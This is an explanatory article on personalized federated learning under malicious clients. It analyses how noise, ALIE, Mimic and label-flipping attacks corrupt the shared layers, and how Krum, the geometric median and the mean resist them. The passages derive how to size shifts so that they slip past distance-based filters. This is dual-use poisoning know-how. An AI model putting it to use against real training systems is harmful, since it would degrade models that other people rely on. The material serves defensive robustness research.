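# Krum and the geometric median in personalized federated learning with malicious clients

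## Federated learning with shared layers and personal heads

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that never leaves its owners. Each owner, such as a phone or a hospital, is a *client*. It trains a copy of the model on its own examples and sends the resulting parameters, the numbers that make up the model, to a central *server*. The server combines the parameters it receives into one model and sends it back to the clients. In *personalized* federated learning, the clients train most of the model together, and each keeps a small final part to itself.

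The server never sees the clients' data, so it can't use that data to check the parameters they send. A faulty or hostile client can therefore send parameters that damage the shared part of the model for everyone. To protect against this, researchers have proposed replacing the server's ordinary average with Krum, which selects one client's parameters, or with the geometric median, which finds a central point among all the clients' parameters.

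### One round of FedAvg

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named federated learning and introduced its standard algorithm, FedAvg (Federated Averaging). In each round, the server sends the current model to a random fraction of the clients, perhaps ten out of a hundred. Each of these clients runs stochastic gradient descent on its own data, taking a few examples at a time and slightly adjusting every parameter in the direction that lowers the model's error on them. After a few passes over its data (*epochs*), the client sends its version back. The server takes the mean of these versions, giving more weight to clients with more examples, and starts the next round from that mean.

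McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit recognizers gave a bad model when the two had started from different random parameters. When the two started from the same parameters and then trained on different examples, their average had a lower error than either. In FedAvg, clients always start from the same parameters, because each one begins the round from the model that the server has just sent. The paper lists clients that send corrupted updates among the practical problems it leaves out of scope.

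### Why one model serves different clients badly

Two people can rate the same photograph differently, but a single model trained to predict how much a person will like it predicts the same rating for both. Arivazhagan, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) used this example in *Federated Learning with Personalization Layers* to argue that ordinary federated learning cannot handle some tasks, however much data the clients have.

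*Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning* (Collins, Hassani and colleagues, 2021) gives a linear example that shows exactly what is lost when all clients use the same model. An input $x$ consists of $d$ numbers. A matrix $B^*$, the same for all clients, reduces it to $k$ features, and client $i$ weighs those features with its own vector $w_i^*$, so its labels are $y = w_i^{*\top}B^{*\top}x$. The common model with the smallest squared error uses the average of the $w_i^*$, and its remaining error is the spread of the clients' weights around that average. If there are two clients and one feature, with weights $+1$ and $-1$, the average is zero, so the best common model predicts zero for every input, although either client could solve its own task with a single weight.

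### The split model and a round of FedRep

The remedy is to cut the model in two. The *shared representation* $\phi$ turns an input into $k$ features, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. The *personal head* $h_i$ turns the features into client $i$'s prediction. Client $i$'s whole model is $q_i = h_i \circ \phi$, which means: apply $\phi$ first, then $h_i$. In the image experiments below, Collins and colleagues took the network's final layer as the head and everything beneath it as $\phi$. They state the goal of training as

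$$\min_{\phi}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{h_i}\ f_i(h_i\circ\phi),$$

where $N$ is the number of all clients and $f_i$ is the expected error on client $i$'s data. The inner minimum stands inside the sum, so every client gets the head that suits it best, and a choice of $\phi$ counts as good if the clients do well on average after each has fitted its head. FedAvg minimizes the same average with one $q$ for everybody.

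Their algorithm, FedRep, works towards this goal in rounds:

1. The server draws a fraction of the clients and sends them the current representation $\phi^{t-1}$.
2. Each sampled client picks up its head where it last left it and makes many gradient steps on it, with $\phi^{t-1}$ fixed.
3. The client then fixes the new head and makes gradient steps on its own copy of the representation, starting from $\phi^{t-1}$.
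4. It returns the changed copy $\phi_i^t$ and nothing else.
5. The server averages the $n$ copies it has received, $\phi^t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \phi_i^t$, and the next round begins.

Clients that the server did not sample keep their old heads. In the CIFAR-10 runs with 100 clients, each sampled client trained its head for ten epochs and the representation for one. The head gets more epochs because it has few parameters, so fitting it well takes little compute, and because a well-fitted head gives better directions for changing $\phi$. In synthetic linear tests, solving exactly for the head recovered the true features faster than taking one or ten gradient steps on it.

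### FedPer, and what personal heads gain

FedPer (Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2019) divides the model into shared and personal layers in the same way but merges steps 2 and 3, so every gradient step updates both parts at once. Apart from the personal layers, which stay on the client, FedPer is the same as FedAvg, as the survey *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* (2021) points out. The personal part can have more than one layer; in some of the FedPer experiments it also included the block of layers before the classifier.

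The order matters because the gradient for $\phi$ passes through the head. In a joint step, the update to the shared parameters depends on the personal parameters from before the step, whereas in alternating training it depends on the newly fitted ones (*Predicting Block-Coordinate Performance via Cross-Curvature*, 2026). At the start of a FedPer round, a client therefore computes its first updates to the shared layers through a head that it fitted to an older $\phi$. This seems to favor FedRep, but Pillutla, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning with Partial Model Personalization*, derived convergence bounds for joint and alternating updates and found that which bound is better depends on the problem.

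Collins and colleagues compared the methods without attackers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each client held pictures from only a few classes. The figures are test accuracies in per cent, averaged over the clients.

| Method | 100 clients, 2 classes each | 100 clients, 5 classes each | 1,000 clients, 2 classes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | 89.79 | 70.68 | 78.30 |
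| FedAvg | 42.65 | 51.78 | 44.31 |
| FedAvg, then a locally refitted last layer | 87.65 | 73.68 | 82.04 |
| FedPer | 87.13 | 73.84 | 81.73 |
| FedRep | 87.70 | 75.68 | 83.27 |

FedAvg performs very poorly until each client retrains the last layer on its own data for ten epochs, after which it nearly catches up. Most of its failure therefore came from the shared last layer, and the layers beneath it had learned something useful. FedRep outperforms FedPer in all three columns, but by less than two points.

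In the top row, with two classes and 500 training images, a client does better alone than with any of the federated methods. Collaboration helps once the task is harder (five classes) or the data scarcer (50 images per client in the last column). This fits the linear theory, in which the number of examples a client needs grows roughly like $d/N + \log N$ with collaboration and like $d$ without it. The advantage of training alone also depends on testing each client only on the kind of data it holds. *Understanding the Statistical Accuracy-Communication Trade-off in Personalized Federated Learning with Minimax Guarantees* (2024) tested similar class-limited clients on all classes, including ones they had never seen, and purely local training did badly throughout.

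### What a malicious client can touch

The usual name for a client that may send the server anything at all is a *Byzantine* client. In the set-up of Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, $f$ of the $n$ clients are Byzantine, $f$ is less than half of $n$, and the server does not know which ones they are. (This $f$, without a subscript, has nothing to do with the error functions $f_i$.)

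In FedRep and FedPer, such a client can affect the others only through the copy of $\phi$ that it returns, which the server averages into the $\phi$ that everyone receives next. Honest clients never send their heads, so the attacker cannot overwrite them. It can only change the features on which those clients will fit their heads. *Byzantine Resilient Federated Multi-Task Representation Learning* (Le and Moothedath, 2025) uses this kind of attack, in which malicious clients train like the others and then alter $\phi$ before sending it. The paper's method, BR-MTRL, trains as FedRep does but replaces the mean with Krum or the geometric median.

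Honest clients can sometimes recover from an attack by refitting their heads. If an attack on the linear model changes $B$ to $BQ$, where $Q$ is any invertible $k \times k$ matrix, the features are mixed but no information is lost. A client that changes its weights from $w$ to $Q^{-1}w$ then gets exactly the same predictions as before.

A head cannot, however, bring back information that $\phi$ no longer passes on. If $\phi$ gives the same features for a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog, every possible head gives the same answer for both. In the linear model, with a damaged $B$ whose columns are orthonormal, the error that remains after client $i$ has found its best head follows directly from the squared loss:

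$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left\|(I - BB^\top)\,B^*w_i^*\right\|^2 .$$

A client's personal head cannot recover the part of the client's true rule that lies outside what $B$ passes on. Say the client's correct weights on three inputs are $(3, 4, 0)$ and the damaged $B$ passes on only the first and third inputs. The best head recovers the 3 but not the 4, which leaves an error of $\frac{1}{2}\cdot 4^2 = 8$. More local data or more training steps on the head will not reduce this error.

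Real networks probably lose features less cleanly than this, but Le and Moothedath saw the same kind of damage in practice. They trained $\phi$ on CIFAR-10 with 90 clients, 20 of them malicious, then froze it and let ten new clients fit heads on it for ten epochs. These clients did markedly worse than new clients given a $\phi$ trained without attackers. Their heads had never been exposed to an attack, so the fault must have been in the representation. During training, honest clients have a chance to repair $\phi$ in step 3 of each round, but their repairs reach the other clients only through the server, which combines them with whatever the malicious clients send next.

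### Two kinds of attacker, and one vector against the mean

The possible damage depends on what the attacker controls. A stronger attacker controls what its client sends and can submit any vector. A weaker one can only corrupt the client's training data, for instance by mislabeling images, while the client's software still trains on that data and sends the result as usual. With plain gradient descent, that result lies no further from $\phi^{t-1}$ than the number of steps times the step size times the largest gradient norm along the way.

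A guarantee that holds against clients sending arbitrary vectors also holds against clients training on corrupted data. Experimental results generalize less easily, because each experiment tests a particular attack. For example, an experiment may test an attacker that could send any vector but only adds random noise to its update.

Against the stronger kind the mean has no protection whatever. If the other clients send $u_1, \dots, u_{n-1}$ and the attacker wants the mean to be $v$, it sends

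$$u_n = n v - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} u_i .$$

If nine honest clients all send 1 and the attacker wants a mean of $-5$, the attacker sends $-59$. The attacker needs to know what the others sent to hit a target exactly, but not to do damage, since changing one client's vector by $nD$ always moves the mean of $n$ vectors by $D$. A weighted mean can be weaker still. In FedPer, clients tell the server how many examples they have, and a malicious client could greatly overstate its count.

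### The two test sets

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, which experimenters must divide among clients themselves. For their setting with 100 clients and two classes per client, Collins and colleagues cut the training images into 200 shards of 250, each from a single class, and gave every client two shards. The method comes from McMahan and colleagues, who applied it to handwritten digits and called the result "pathological"; their own CIFAR-10 clients all had the same mixture of classes. A client with two equally common classes gets about 50% accuracy by always guessing the same one, so an accuracy near 50% in the two-class setting may mean that the model has learned nothing. With five equally common classes, the same strategy gets about 20%.

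FEMNIST consists of handwritten characters and is naturally split by writer. Clients in such a split differ mainly in their inputs, because handwriting varies, and $\phi$ has to handle much of this variation. Clients in the CIFAR-10 split differ in which labels occur, and a personal head can adjust for that.

It is doubtful that the FEMNIST experiments divide the data by writer. Le and Moothedath say they partitioned it that way, but they also list 150 clients with three classes each, and few people who fill in a handwriting form use only three different characters. Collins and colleagues also use 150 clients with three classes each, drawn from ten letters. Their client sizes follow a log-normal distribution with an average of 148 images, and they do not mention dividing the data by writer. Le and Moothedath may have adopted this setup, although they report 124,800 training images, far more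 than 150 clients of that size would hold. Their FEMNIST figures are safer to read as results for clients with a few characters each than as evidence about differences in handwriting.

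## Noise added to the shared layers

In the attack that Le and Moothedath used against BR-MTRL, a malicious client trains its copy $\phi_i$ of the shared layers honestly and then sends

$$\tilde\phi_i = \phi_i + \sigma z_i, \qquad z_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

in place of $\phi_i$. The vector $z_i$ holds one random number for each shared parameter, all of them independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The factor $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. The client draws a new $z_i$ every round and needs to know nothing about what the others send. Le and Moothedath give no value for $\sigma$, so the value of 0.1 used below is only an illustration.

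### How far the mean moves

Suppose the shared layers have $p$ parameters. The squared length of $z_i$ is a sum of $p$ squares that average 1 each, so it is close to $p$, and the noise has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{p}$. For $p = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the length is about 100. With this many parameters, it hardly varies from draw to draw (its standard deviation is about 0.07).

If $f$ of the $n$ copies carry noise, the server's mean contains the honest training of all $n$ clients plus the term $\frac{\sigma}{n}\sum_j z_j$, where the sum runs over the malicious clients. Variances of independent numbers add, so each entry of the sum has standard deviation $\sqrt{f}$, and the mean moves by about

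$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{fp}}{n}.$$

With $n = 20$ and $f = 4$, this gives $0.1 \cdot \sqrt{4{,}000{,}000}\,/\,20 = 10$. The four noise vectors partly cancel. If all four clients had sent the same noise, the mean would have moved by 20.

These values of $n$ and $f$ are the averages in Le and Moothedath's CIFAR-10 runs, where 20 of the 100 clients are malicious and the server samples 20 clients per round. The number of malicious clients in a round varies. It is between two and six in nearly nine rounds out of ten, which moves the mean by 7 to 12. Malicious clients can even be a majority of the sample, though in this setting they make up half or more of it in fewer than one round in a thousand. Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, avoided the problem by having every client take part in every round.

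### Comparison with an honest update

To judge whether 10 is large, we can compare it with the length of an honest client's update, which is the difference between the copy the client returns and the $\phi^{t-1}$ it received. Le and Moothedath's clients train the shared layers for one epoch with a learning rate of 0.01 and momentum of 0.9. Each step therefore also repeats 90% of the previous one, which can make a step up to ten times longer. If a client has 500 images and uses ten at a time, it takes 50 steps, and if its gradients have a length of about 1, its update can be no longer than $50 \cdot 0.01 \cdot 10 = 5$. In practice the update will be shorter because the steps don't all point the same way. The batch size and gradient length are guesses, and gradients ten times as long would raise the limit to 50. If the guesses are right, the noise moves the mean at least twice as far in each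 round as honest training does.

The noise does not, however, push $\phi$ backwards. In a million dimensions a random vector is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction, and a shift of length 10 has a component of only about 0.01 along the direction in which the honest clients were heading. The harm comes from all the other directions. For small shifts, the expected loss rises by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}s^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H), \qquad s = \frac{\sigma\sqrt{f}}{n},$$

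where $s$ is the noise left on each parameter of the mean (0.01 in the example) and $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the curvature of the loss added up over all $p$ parameters. A single parameter may matter very little, but the noise disturbs a million of them at once. Weights in neural networks are also small numbers. A layer with 1,000 inputs typically starts with weights of around 0.03, so the noise on the mean is about a third of the size of a typical weight, and the noise in a single malicious copy is about three times that size.

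### Why the shared layers never settle

One bad round would do little lasting damage, since honest clients would train the error away. But the malicious clients add fresh noise in every round. To see the effect, let $e^t$ be one parameter's distance from its best value after round $t$, and suppose that honest training removes a fraction $a$ of it per round:

$$e^t = (1-a)\,e^{t-1} + \xi^t,$$

where $\xi^t$ is that round's noise, with standard deviation $s$. The variance of $e^t$ stops changing when it reaches $s^2/(1-(1-a)^2)$. For $a = 0.1$, the remaining error is about 2.3 times the noise of a single round, so $\phi$ hovers at a distance of about 23 from where it should be, however long training goes on. In directions where the loss is flat, $a$ is zero and nothing pulls $\phi$ back. If that held for all parameters, the error would grow with the square root of the number of rounds and reach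 100 after 100 rounds.

The noise in the experiments of Li and colleagues has a mean of 0.1 instead of 0, and a variance of 0.1. With four such clients among 20, every parameter of the average shifts by 0.02 in the same direction each round, on top of the random part. This shift doesn't cancel between clients or between rounds, and with $a = 0.1$ it builds up to an error of 0.2 on every parameter.

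Research on federated learning over unreliable radio links has studied nearly the same problem, except that the noise there is unintentional and affects every client. In *Federated Learning over Noisy Channels*, Wei and Shen (2021) analyzed FedAvg when the server receives each client's parameters with zero-mean noise. They proved that FedAvg keeps its usual speed of convergence if the ratio of the parameters' squared length to the noise's squared length grows with the square of the round number. The noise in round 100 should therefore be a hundredth as long as in round 1, but a malicious client has no reason to reduce its noise. The condition is only shown to be sufficient, so violating it doesn't prove that training fails, but the result fits the simple model above.

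Lowering the learning rate, a common remedy for noisy training, probably backfires against this attack. *Improved Convergence Analysis and SNR Control Strategies for Federated Learning* (Upadhyay and Hashemi, 2023) bounds the average squared gradient of stochastic gradient descent with noisy messages. Noise of constant variance $U^2$ adds a term $\eta L U^2$ to the bound, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change. More rounds don't shrink this term, but a smaller $\eta$ does, because the learning rate multiplies the noise in their model. A malicious client instead adds its noise $\xi$ directly to the parameters, so the learning rate doesn't scale it. Substituting $U = \|\xi\|/\eta$ turns the term into $L\|\xi\|^2/\eta$, which grows as $\eta$ falls. Honest clients then take smaller steps and correct less per round, while the noise stays the same.

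### Strong noise is easy to find

A server that compares the distances between copies can easily handle noise of this size. If two honest copies are a distance $D$ apart, a noisy copy is about $\sqrt{D^2 + \sigma^2 p}$ from an honest one and about $\sqrt{D^2 + 2\sigma^2 p}$ from another noisy one, because the noise is almost perpendicular to everything else and so squared lengths add. When the noise is strong, $D$ hardly matters, and the two distances are close to $\sigma\sqrt{p}$ and $\sigma\sqrt{2p}$.

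With $D = 5$ in the running example, the 16 honest copies form a cluster whose members are 5 apart, while each noisy copy lies 100 from the cluster and 141 from the other noisy copies. The malicious clients cannot form a cluster of their own, because they are closer to the honest clients than to each other. A noisy copy also cannot land among the honest ones by chance, as it often would if the model had a single parameter, because with a million parameters the length of the noise is practically fixed.

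An attacker could lower $\sigma$. At $\sigma = 0.005$ the noise is as long as the distance between honest copies, and a noisy copy lies about 7 from the honest ones. An honest client with unusual data could easily lie that far out, so distance no longer reliably separates the two. But the mean now moves by only 0.5, and the expected rise in loss, which is proportional to $\sigma^2$, is 400 times smaller than before. Noise that does not dominate the randomness of stochastic gradient descent leaves the rate of convergence intact, a principle Wei and Shen call "flying under the radar". The effect is small partly because averaging reduces the noise. A rule that outputs a single client's copy, as Krum does, would pass on the full noise of length 5 if it chose a malicious client.

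So independent noise gives an attacker a poor trade-off, because it does little to the mean unless it is strong enough to be obvious. Other attacks avoid this trade-off.

### ALIE: small shifts in the same direction

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, proposed the attack now known as ALIE, after the paper's title. The malicious clients first train honestly and compare their results. For each parameter $j$ they compute the mean $\mu_j$ and the standard deviation $s_j$ of their own copies, as an estimate of the spread among all clients. Then every one of them sends the same vector, with entries

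$$\mu_j + z\,s_j .$$

The number $z$ is chosen so that enough honest clients probably lie even further out. For 20 clients, a majority is 11, so four attackers need seven honest clients beyond them. In a normal distribution, this gives $z \approx 0.39$. Baruch and colleagues work through a case with 24 attackers among 50 clients, who need only two honest clients beyond them and can go as far as $z = 1.75$. (In their experiments with 20 to 24% malicious clients they used $z = 1$ and $z = 1.5$, where their own formula gives 0.5 to 0.6, so those experiments test a bolder attack than the one they derived.)

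ALIE works well against distance-based defenses because the malicious copy can be closer to the honest copies than they are to one another. If honest copies scatter independently around their mean at a typical distance $S$, two of them lie $\sqrt{2}\,S$ apart. The ALIE vector lies $zS$ from the mean, so it is $\sqrt{1+z^2}\,S$ from an honest copy, which is the smaller distance for any $z$ below 1. With honest copies 5 apart and $z = 0.39$, the malicious copy lies about 3.8 from them. Estimating the mean from only four clients raises this to about 4.2, which is still less than 5.

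ALIE's shift is small in each round but can point the same way every time. In the example, ALIE moves the mean by about 0.27 per round, less than the weak noise ($\sigma = 0.005$) does. After 100 rounds without correction, ALIE has moved the mean by 27 and the noise has moved it by 5, because repeated shifts in the same direction add up in full while random ones mostly cancel. Networks can be sensitive to such shifts. When Baruch and colleagues shifted every parameter of every client by half a standard deviation, with no defence in place, the best accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network with about a million parameters fell from 59.6% to 28.4%.

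Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that this weakness is general. Krum and the geometric median use only the current round's updates, with no record of what each client sent before. For any such method, there is a training problem on which attackers can maintain an error proportional to the malicious share times the variance of the honest gradients, no matter how many rounds follow. This holds even if all clients draw their data from the same distribution. Because the result is a worst case, it doesn't predict how much accuracy a particular network will lose, but it does mean that a better formula for combining one round's updates can't remove the problem entirely.

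### Mimic: copying an honest client

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes the Mimic attack, in which all malicious clients pick one honest client and send exactly what it sends, whereas ALIE copies only lie close to the honest updates. No filter can tell the Mimic copies from the original by their content. With 4 copies among 20 clients, the chosen client's update counts for 25% of the mean instead of 5%, so its data influence $\phi$ far more than any other client's.

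Copying an honest client would hardly matter if all clients had the same kind of data. If each client had only two of the ten classes, the shared layers would learn more about the copied client's two classes and less about the other eight. To do the most harm, the attackers watch the honest updates for about one epoch, find the direction in which they vary most, and copy the client furthest along it. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses a more cautious version, in which the attackers copy whichever outlying honest client has the most other honest updates near it.

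The distances in the running example ($n = 20$, $f = 4$, $p = 1{,}000{,}000$, honest copies 5 apart) are calculated from the formulas above, not measured.

| Attack | Distance to honest copies | Distance between malicious copies | Shift of the mean in one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 100 | 141 | 10 |
| Noise, $\sigma = 0.005$ | 7.1 | 8.7 | 0.5 |
| ALIE, $z = 0.39$ | 3.8 | 0 | 0.27 |
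| Mimic | 0 to the copied client, 5 to the others | 0 | 0.7 |

### What passing a noise test proves

A server could discard every copy at a distance of more than 20 from most of the others and average the rest. In the example, this would remove all the strong noise and nothing else, but it would also accept every ALIE and every Mimic copy. A more refined rule that rewards closeness may even favor the attackers, because identical copies are at distance zero from one another, an advantage that no honest client has by itself.

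Le and Moothedath tested BR-MTRL only against the noise attack. Other researchers usually test harder cases. The Fashion-MNIST experiments in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) include ALIE, Mimic and three other attacks, but not plain noise. Toso and colleagues tested shared layers with personal heads against ALIE and Mimic, with 5 malicious clients for every 50 honest ones in a round.

Resistance to ALIE also doesn't imply resistance to cruder attacks. In tests by Baruch and colleagues, the plain mean withstood ALIE better than Krum did because averaging diluted the small shifts, but a single client can move the mean anywhere by sending a huge vector. Baruch and colleagues point out that attackers who don't know the server's rule can combine the two attacks, with one client sending the huge vector in case the server uses the mean and the rest using ALIE.

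## Flipped labels and how they reach the shared layers

*Label flipping* requires less control over a client than adding noise does, because the client trains as usual but on wrong labels. Peng, Li and Ling (2024), in *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators Under Label Poisoning Attacks*, give the example of hackers who mark spam as legitimate mail in a system that learns from its users. The hackers don't need to break into the software to do this.

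### Variants of the attack

Several different attacks share the name:

- In a fixed exchange, each class takes the name of another, and no two classes get the same name. Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiFLipper*, swap 0 with 1, 2 with 3 and so on. Peng, Li and Ling change label $b$ to $9-b$.
- An attacker can relabel one class as another, for instance by calling every cat a dog and leaving the dogs as they are. The two classes then merge.
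- With random labels, the new label has nothing to do with the image. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FNBench*, a comparison of methods for federated learning with wrong labels, flip a chosen fraction of each client's labels to random classes.
- In dynamic flipping, which Peng, Li and Ling also test, each image gets the label that the current model considers least likely, so the wrong labels change during training.

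### From a wrong label to the gradient of φ

Let $z = \phi(x)$ be the features of an image $x$. A softmax head has one row of weights $w_k$ for each class $k$. It computes the scores $w_k^\top z$ and converts them into probabilities $p_k$ that add up to 1. The loss for an image with label $y$ is $-\log p_y$, and its gradient with respect to the features is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} = \sum_k p_k w_k - w_y .$$

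Training moves against this gradient, so it pushes the features towards the row of the labeled class and away from the average row. By the chain rule, the gradient for the shared layers is $\nabla_\phi \ell = J^\top \,\partial\ell/\partial z$, where the matrix $J$ contains the derivative of each feature with respect to each shared parameter. If the label is $y'$ instead of $y$, the gradient at the features changes by $w_y - w_{y'}$. The wrong label therefore affects the gradient for $\phi$ only through the difference between these two rows of the head.

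A wrong label does the most damage when the model confidently predicts the correct one. Suppose the head uses one feature, $z$, its cat row is $+1$ and its dog row is $-1$. For a cat picture with $z = 1$, the head gives "cat" a probability of 0.88. With the correct label, the gradient with respect to $z$ is $-0.24$, so training raises $z$ a little. With the label "dog", the gradient is $1.76$, so training lowers $z$ more than seven times as strongly.

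### Why a personal head can absorb an exchange

The push of 1.76 assumes that the head's rows are still in the true order. In FedAvg, they are at the start of each round, because the server sends the head with the rest of the model. In FedRep and FedPer, the malicious client keeps its own head and trains it on the same flipped labels. The following argument is a derivation, not an experimental result.

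Let $\pi$ be a fixed exchange that turns label $k$ into $\pi(k)$, and let $\tilde f_i$ be client $i$'s error on the flipped labels. Take any head $h$ and move its row for class $k$, including any bias, to position $\pi(k)$. Call the result $\pi h$. The probability that $h$ gave to the true label is now the probability that $\pi h$ gives to the flipped one, so

$$\tilde f_i(\pi h\circ\phi) = f_i(h\circ\phi).$$

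Every possible head is a rearrangement of some other head. The best achievable error is therefore the same on both sets of labels:

$$\min_{h_i}\tilde f_i(h_i\circ\phi) = \min_{h_i} f_i(h_i\circ\phi)\quad\text{for every }\phi .$$

Two functions of $\phi$ that are equal everywhere also have equal gradients. If the malicious client fits its head fully, it pushes the shared layers in the same direction as it would with correct labels. (If a head can separate the training images perfectly, the minimum may not exist, because larger weights always lower the loss. A penalty on the squared weights fixes this, and rearranging rows doesn't change the penalty.)

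In the example, the client's fitted head has $+1$ in the dog row and $-1$ in the cat row. A cat picture labeled "dog" again has a gradient of $-0.24$. The flipped labels can also be classes the client doesn't have. Under $b \to 9-b$, a CIFAR-10 client with only cats (class 3) and dogs (class 5) labels its cats as frogs and its dogs as deer. Its head learns to use the frog and deer rows, and $\phi$ still learns to distinguish cats from dogs.

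The head doesn't need to be fully fitted if the client has flipped its labels since the first round and started from its own random head. Training on flipped labels from a random head matches, at every step, training on true labels from the same head with its outputs rearranged, and the two starting heads are equally likely. This is true of both FedPer's joint steps and FedRep's alternating ones.

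The malicious client's own predictions are wrong on true labels, so averaging accuracy over all clients would show damage even if no honest client lost accuracy. With 20% of clients malicious, the average could fall by up to a fifth of its value. Accuracy should therefore be averaged over honest clients only.

### Label attacks that the head cannot absorb

The argument holds only if the relabeling is one-to-one on the client's data. Relabeling cats as dogs breaks this condition only for a client that has both classes. If a client has cats and one other class chosen at random, the other class is dogs in one case out of nine, and in the other eight the relabeling is still one-to-one. A client with only cats and dogs, all labeled "dog", can lower its loss almost to zero by always predicting "dog". Its training then tends to change $\phi$ very little, which dilutes the honest clients' progress.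 If the client also has trucks, its training pulls cat and dog features towards the same row and away from the truck row.

Random labels also remove the client's useful information. With unlimited data, the best head gives every class the same probability and has equal rows, so the gradient at the features is zero. With a few hundred images and fixed random labels, the client can lower its loss by memorizing individual images, which changes $\phi$. If a client with two classes swaps half of its labels at random, the labels likewise carry no information. Swapping all of them would keep the information intact, so with a personal head, flipping more labels can do less harm.

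When a client begins to flip labels halfway through training, its head still fits the true labels. In FedRep, the head trains for ten epochs before the client changes $\phi$, so it has time to adapt to the flipped labels. In FedPer, the first updates to $\phi$ pass through the old head and push the features in the wrong direction. Dynamic flipping can prolong this mismatch because it targets the least likely labels, which change as the head learns.

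A more capable attacker can make the mismatch permanent by fitting the head on true labels in step 2 of each FedRep round and training $\phi$ on flipped labels in step 3. In the example, this gives the full push of 1.76. The attacker must control the training process, or at least which labels the software reads at each step.

Attackers can also label by a property unrelated to the classes, such as a picture's brightness. The head fits these labels well, and $\phi$ learns brightness. The linear model from the first section shows when this displaces useful features. Suppose the inputs are independent and have the same variance, and each client's labels depend on a single input. The best shared features are then the inputs with the largest sums of squared weights over all clients. For example, suppose there are ten clients and the shared layers can keep two features. Five honest clients use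 input 1 with weight 1, three honest clients use input 2 with weight 1, and two attackers label by input 3 with weight $s$. The sums are 5, 3 and $2s^2$. For $s=1$, the shared layers keep inputs 1 and 2, so the attack has no effect on them. For $s=2$, the third sum is 8, so input 3 replaces input 2, and no head can repair this for the three clients that need input 2. Reversing the sign of the attackers' labels makes no difference, since the sums use squared weights.

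### Flipped labels with one common model

A direct test of the derivation would run FedRep twice, changing only whether the same clients use true or exchanged labels. If the derivation holds, the honest clients should be about equally accurate in both runs. Experiments on Ditto, which gives each client a complete personal model, and on a shared encoder for aircraft-engine data also include label attacks. The experiments by Rahman and colleagues, by Jiang and colleagues, and by Peng, Li and Ling train one model with a shared head, so they don't test the derivation, but they show how much harm exchanged labels do without personal heads.

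Rahman and colleagues made 40% of all clients swap pairs of labels, and every client took part in every round. On handwritten digits (MNIST) divided evenly among clients, the plain mean had an accuracy of 51.9%, averaged over all rounds, while several defenses reached about 97%. A fitted personal head should completely absorb this kind of swap.

Jiang and colleagues found that random labels damage the features themselves. As the share of wrong labels grew, the features of test images spread less widely in different directions. The representation was collapsing into fewer dimensions, which a new head cannot undo. They spread the wrong labels over all clients, with rates rising from 0 for the first client to 40% or 80% for the last, so there was no clear minority of malicious clients. On CIFAR-10 with five single-class shards per client and rates up to 40%, the mean reached an F1 score (a measure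 that combines precision and recall) of 60.1%, the geometric median 60.6% and Krum 20.3%.

### When the mean beats robust rules

Peng, Li and Ling argue that if clients' data differ enough, the mean can withstand label flipping better than rules designed to resist attackers. In their setting, all clients compute a gradient of one common model at every step and the server combines the gradients. The malicious share $\delta = f/n$ thus refers to all clients. Let $F$ be the average loss of the honest clients. Besides assuming that $F$ is bounded below and has a gradient that changes smoothly, the theorems use two distances:

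- $\xi$, the largest distance between an honest client's gradient and $\nabla F$, which measures heterogeneity;
- $A$, the largest distance between a malicious client's gradient and $\nabla F$.

A robust rule in their sense has an output no further from the honest mean than $\rho$ times the distance of the furthest honest gradient from that mean. No rule can have a $\rho$ below $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ or 1, whichever is smaller. After $T$ steps of size $\gamma$, they prove

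$$\|\nabla F(\hat x)\|^2 \le \frac{8\,(F(x^0)-F^*)}{\gamma T} + \begin{cases}10\,\rho^2\xi^2 & \text{for a robust rule,}\\ 10\,\delta^2A^2 & \text{for the mean,}\end{cases}$$

where $x^0$ is the starting model, $F^*$ a lower bound on the loss, and $\hat x$ the model from the step with the smallest combined gradient. The first term disappears with more training, and the second doesn't. The term for the mean has a simple origin: a fraction $\delta$ of the gradients is off by at most $A$, so their average is off by at most $\delta A$. With 10% malicious clients, the best possible $\rho$ is 0.125, and the mean has the smaller bound whenever $A$ is below $1.25\,\xi$.

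In a longer version of the paper, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis to gradients from single examples with momentum. They also proved that every method that ignores which client sent which gradient has a worst-case squared gradient of at least the order of $\delta^2\min\{A^2,\xi^2\}$. The proof uses two situations in which the server receives the same set of gradients but different clients are honest. The true gradients in the two situations differ by $\delta\min\{A,\xi\}$, so any single answer must be wrong by at least half that difference in one of them. When $A$ is at most a constant times $\xi$, the mean is within a constant factor of the best such method.

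For softmax regression with non-negative inputs, Peng and colleagues prove that wrong labels cannot make $A$ arbitrarily large, and that $A$ and $\xi$ are of the same order if each honest client has a class to itself. However, the constants in their bounds are loose. With nine honest clients, ten classes and inputs of similar size, the bounds only guarantee that $A$ is below about $7.9\,\xi$, which is too weak to show that the mean does better at $\delta = 0.1$. Their experiments give stronger support, since the measured $A$ and $\xi$ were close whenever each client had one class, including with neural networks.

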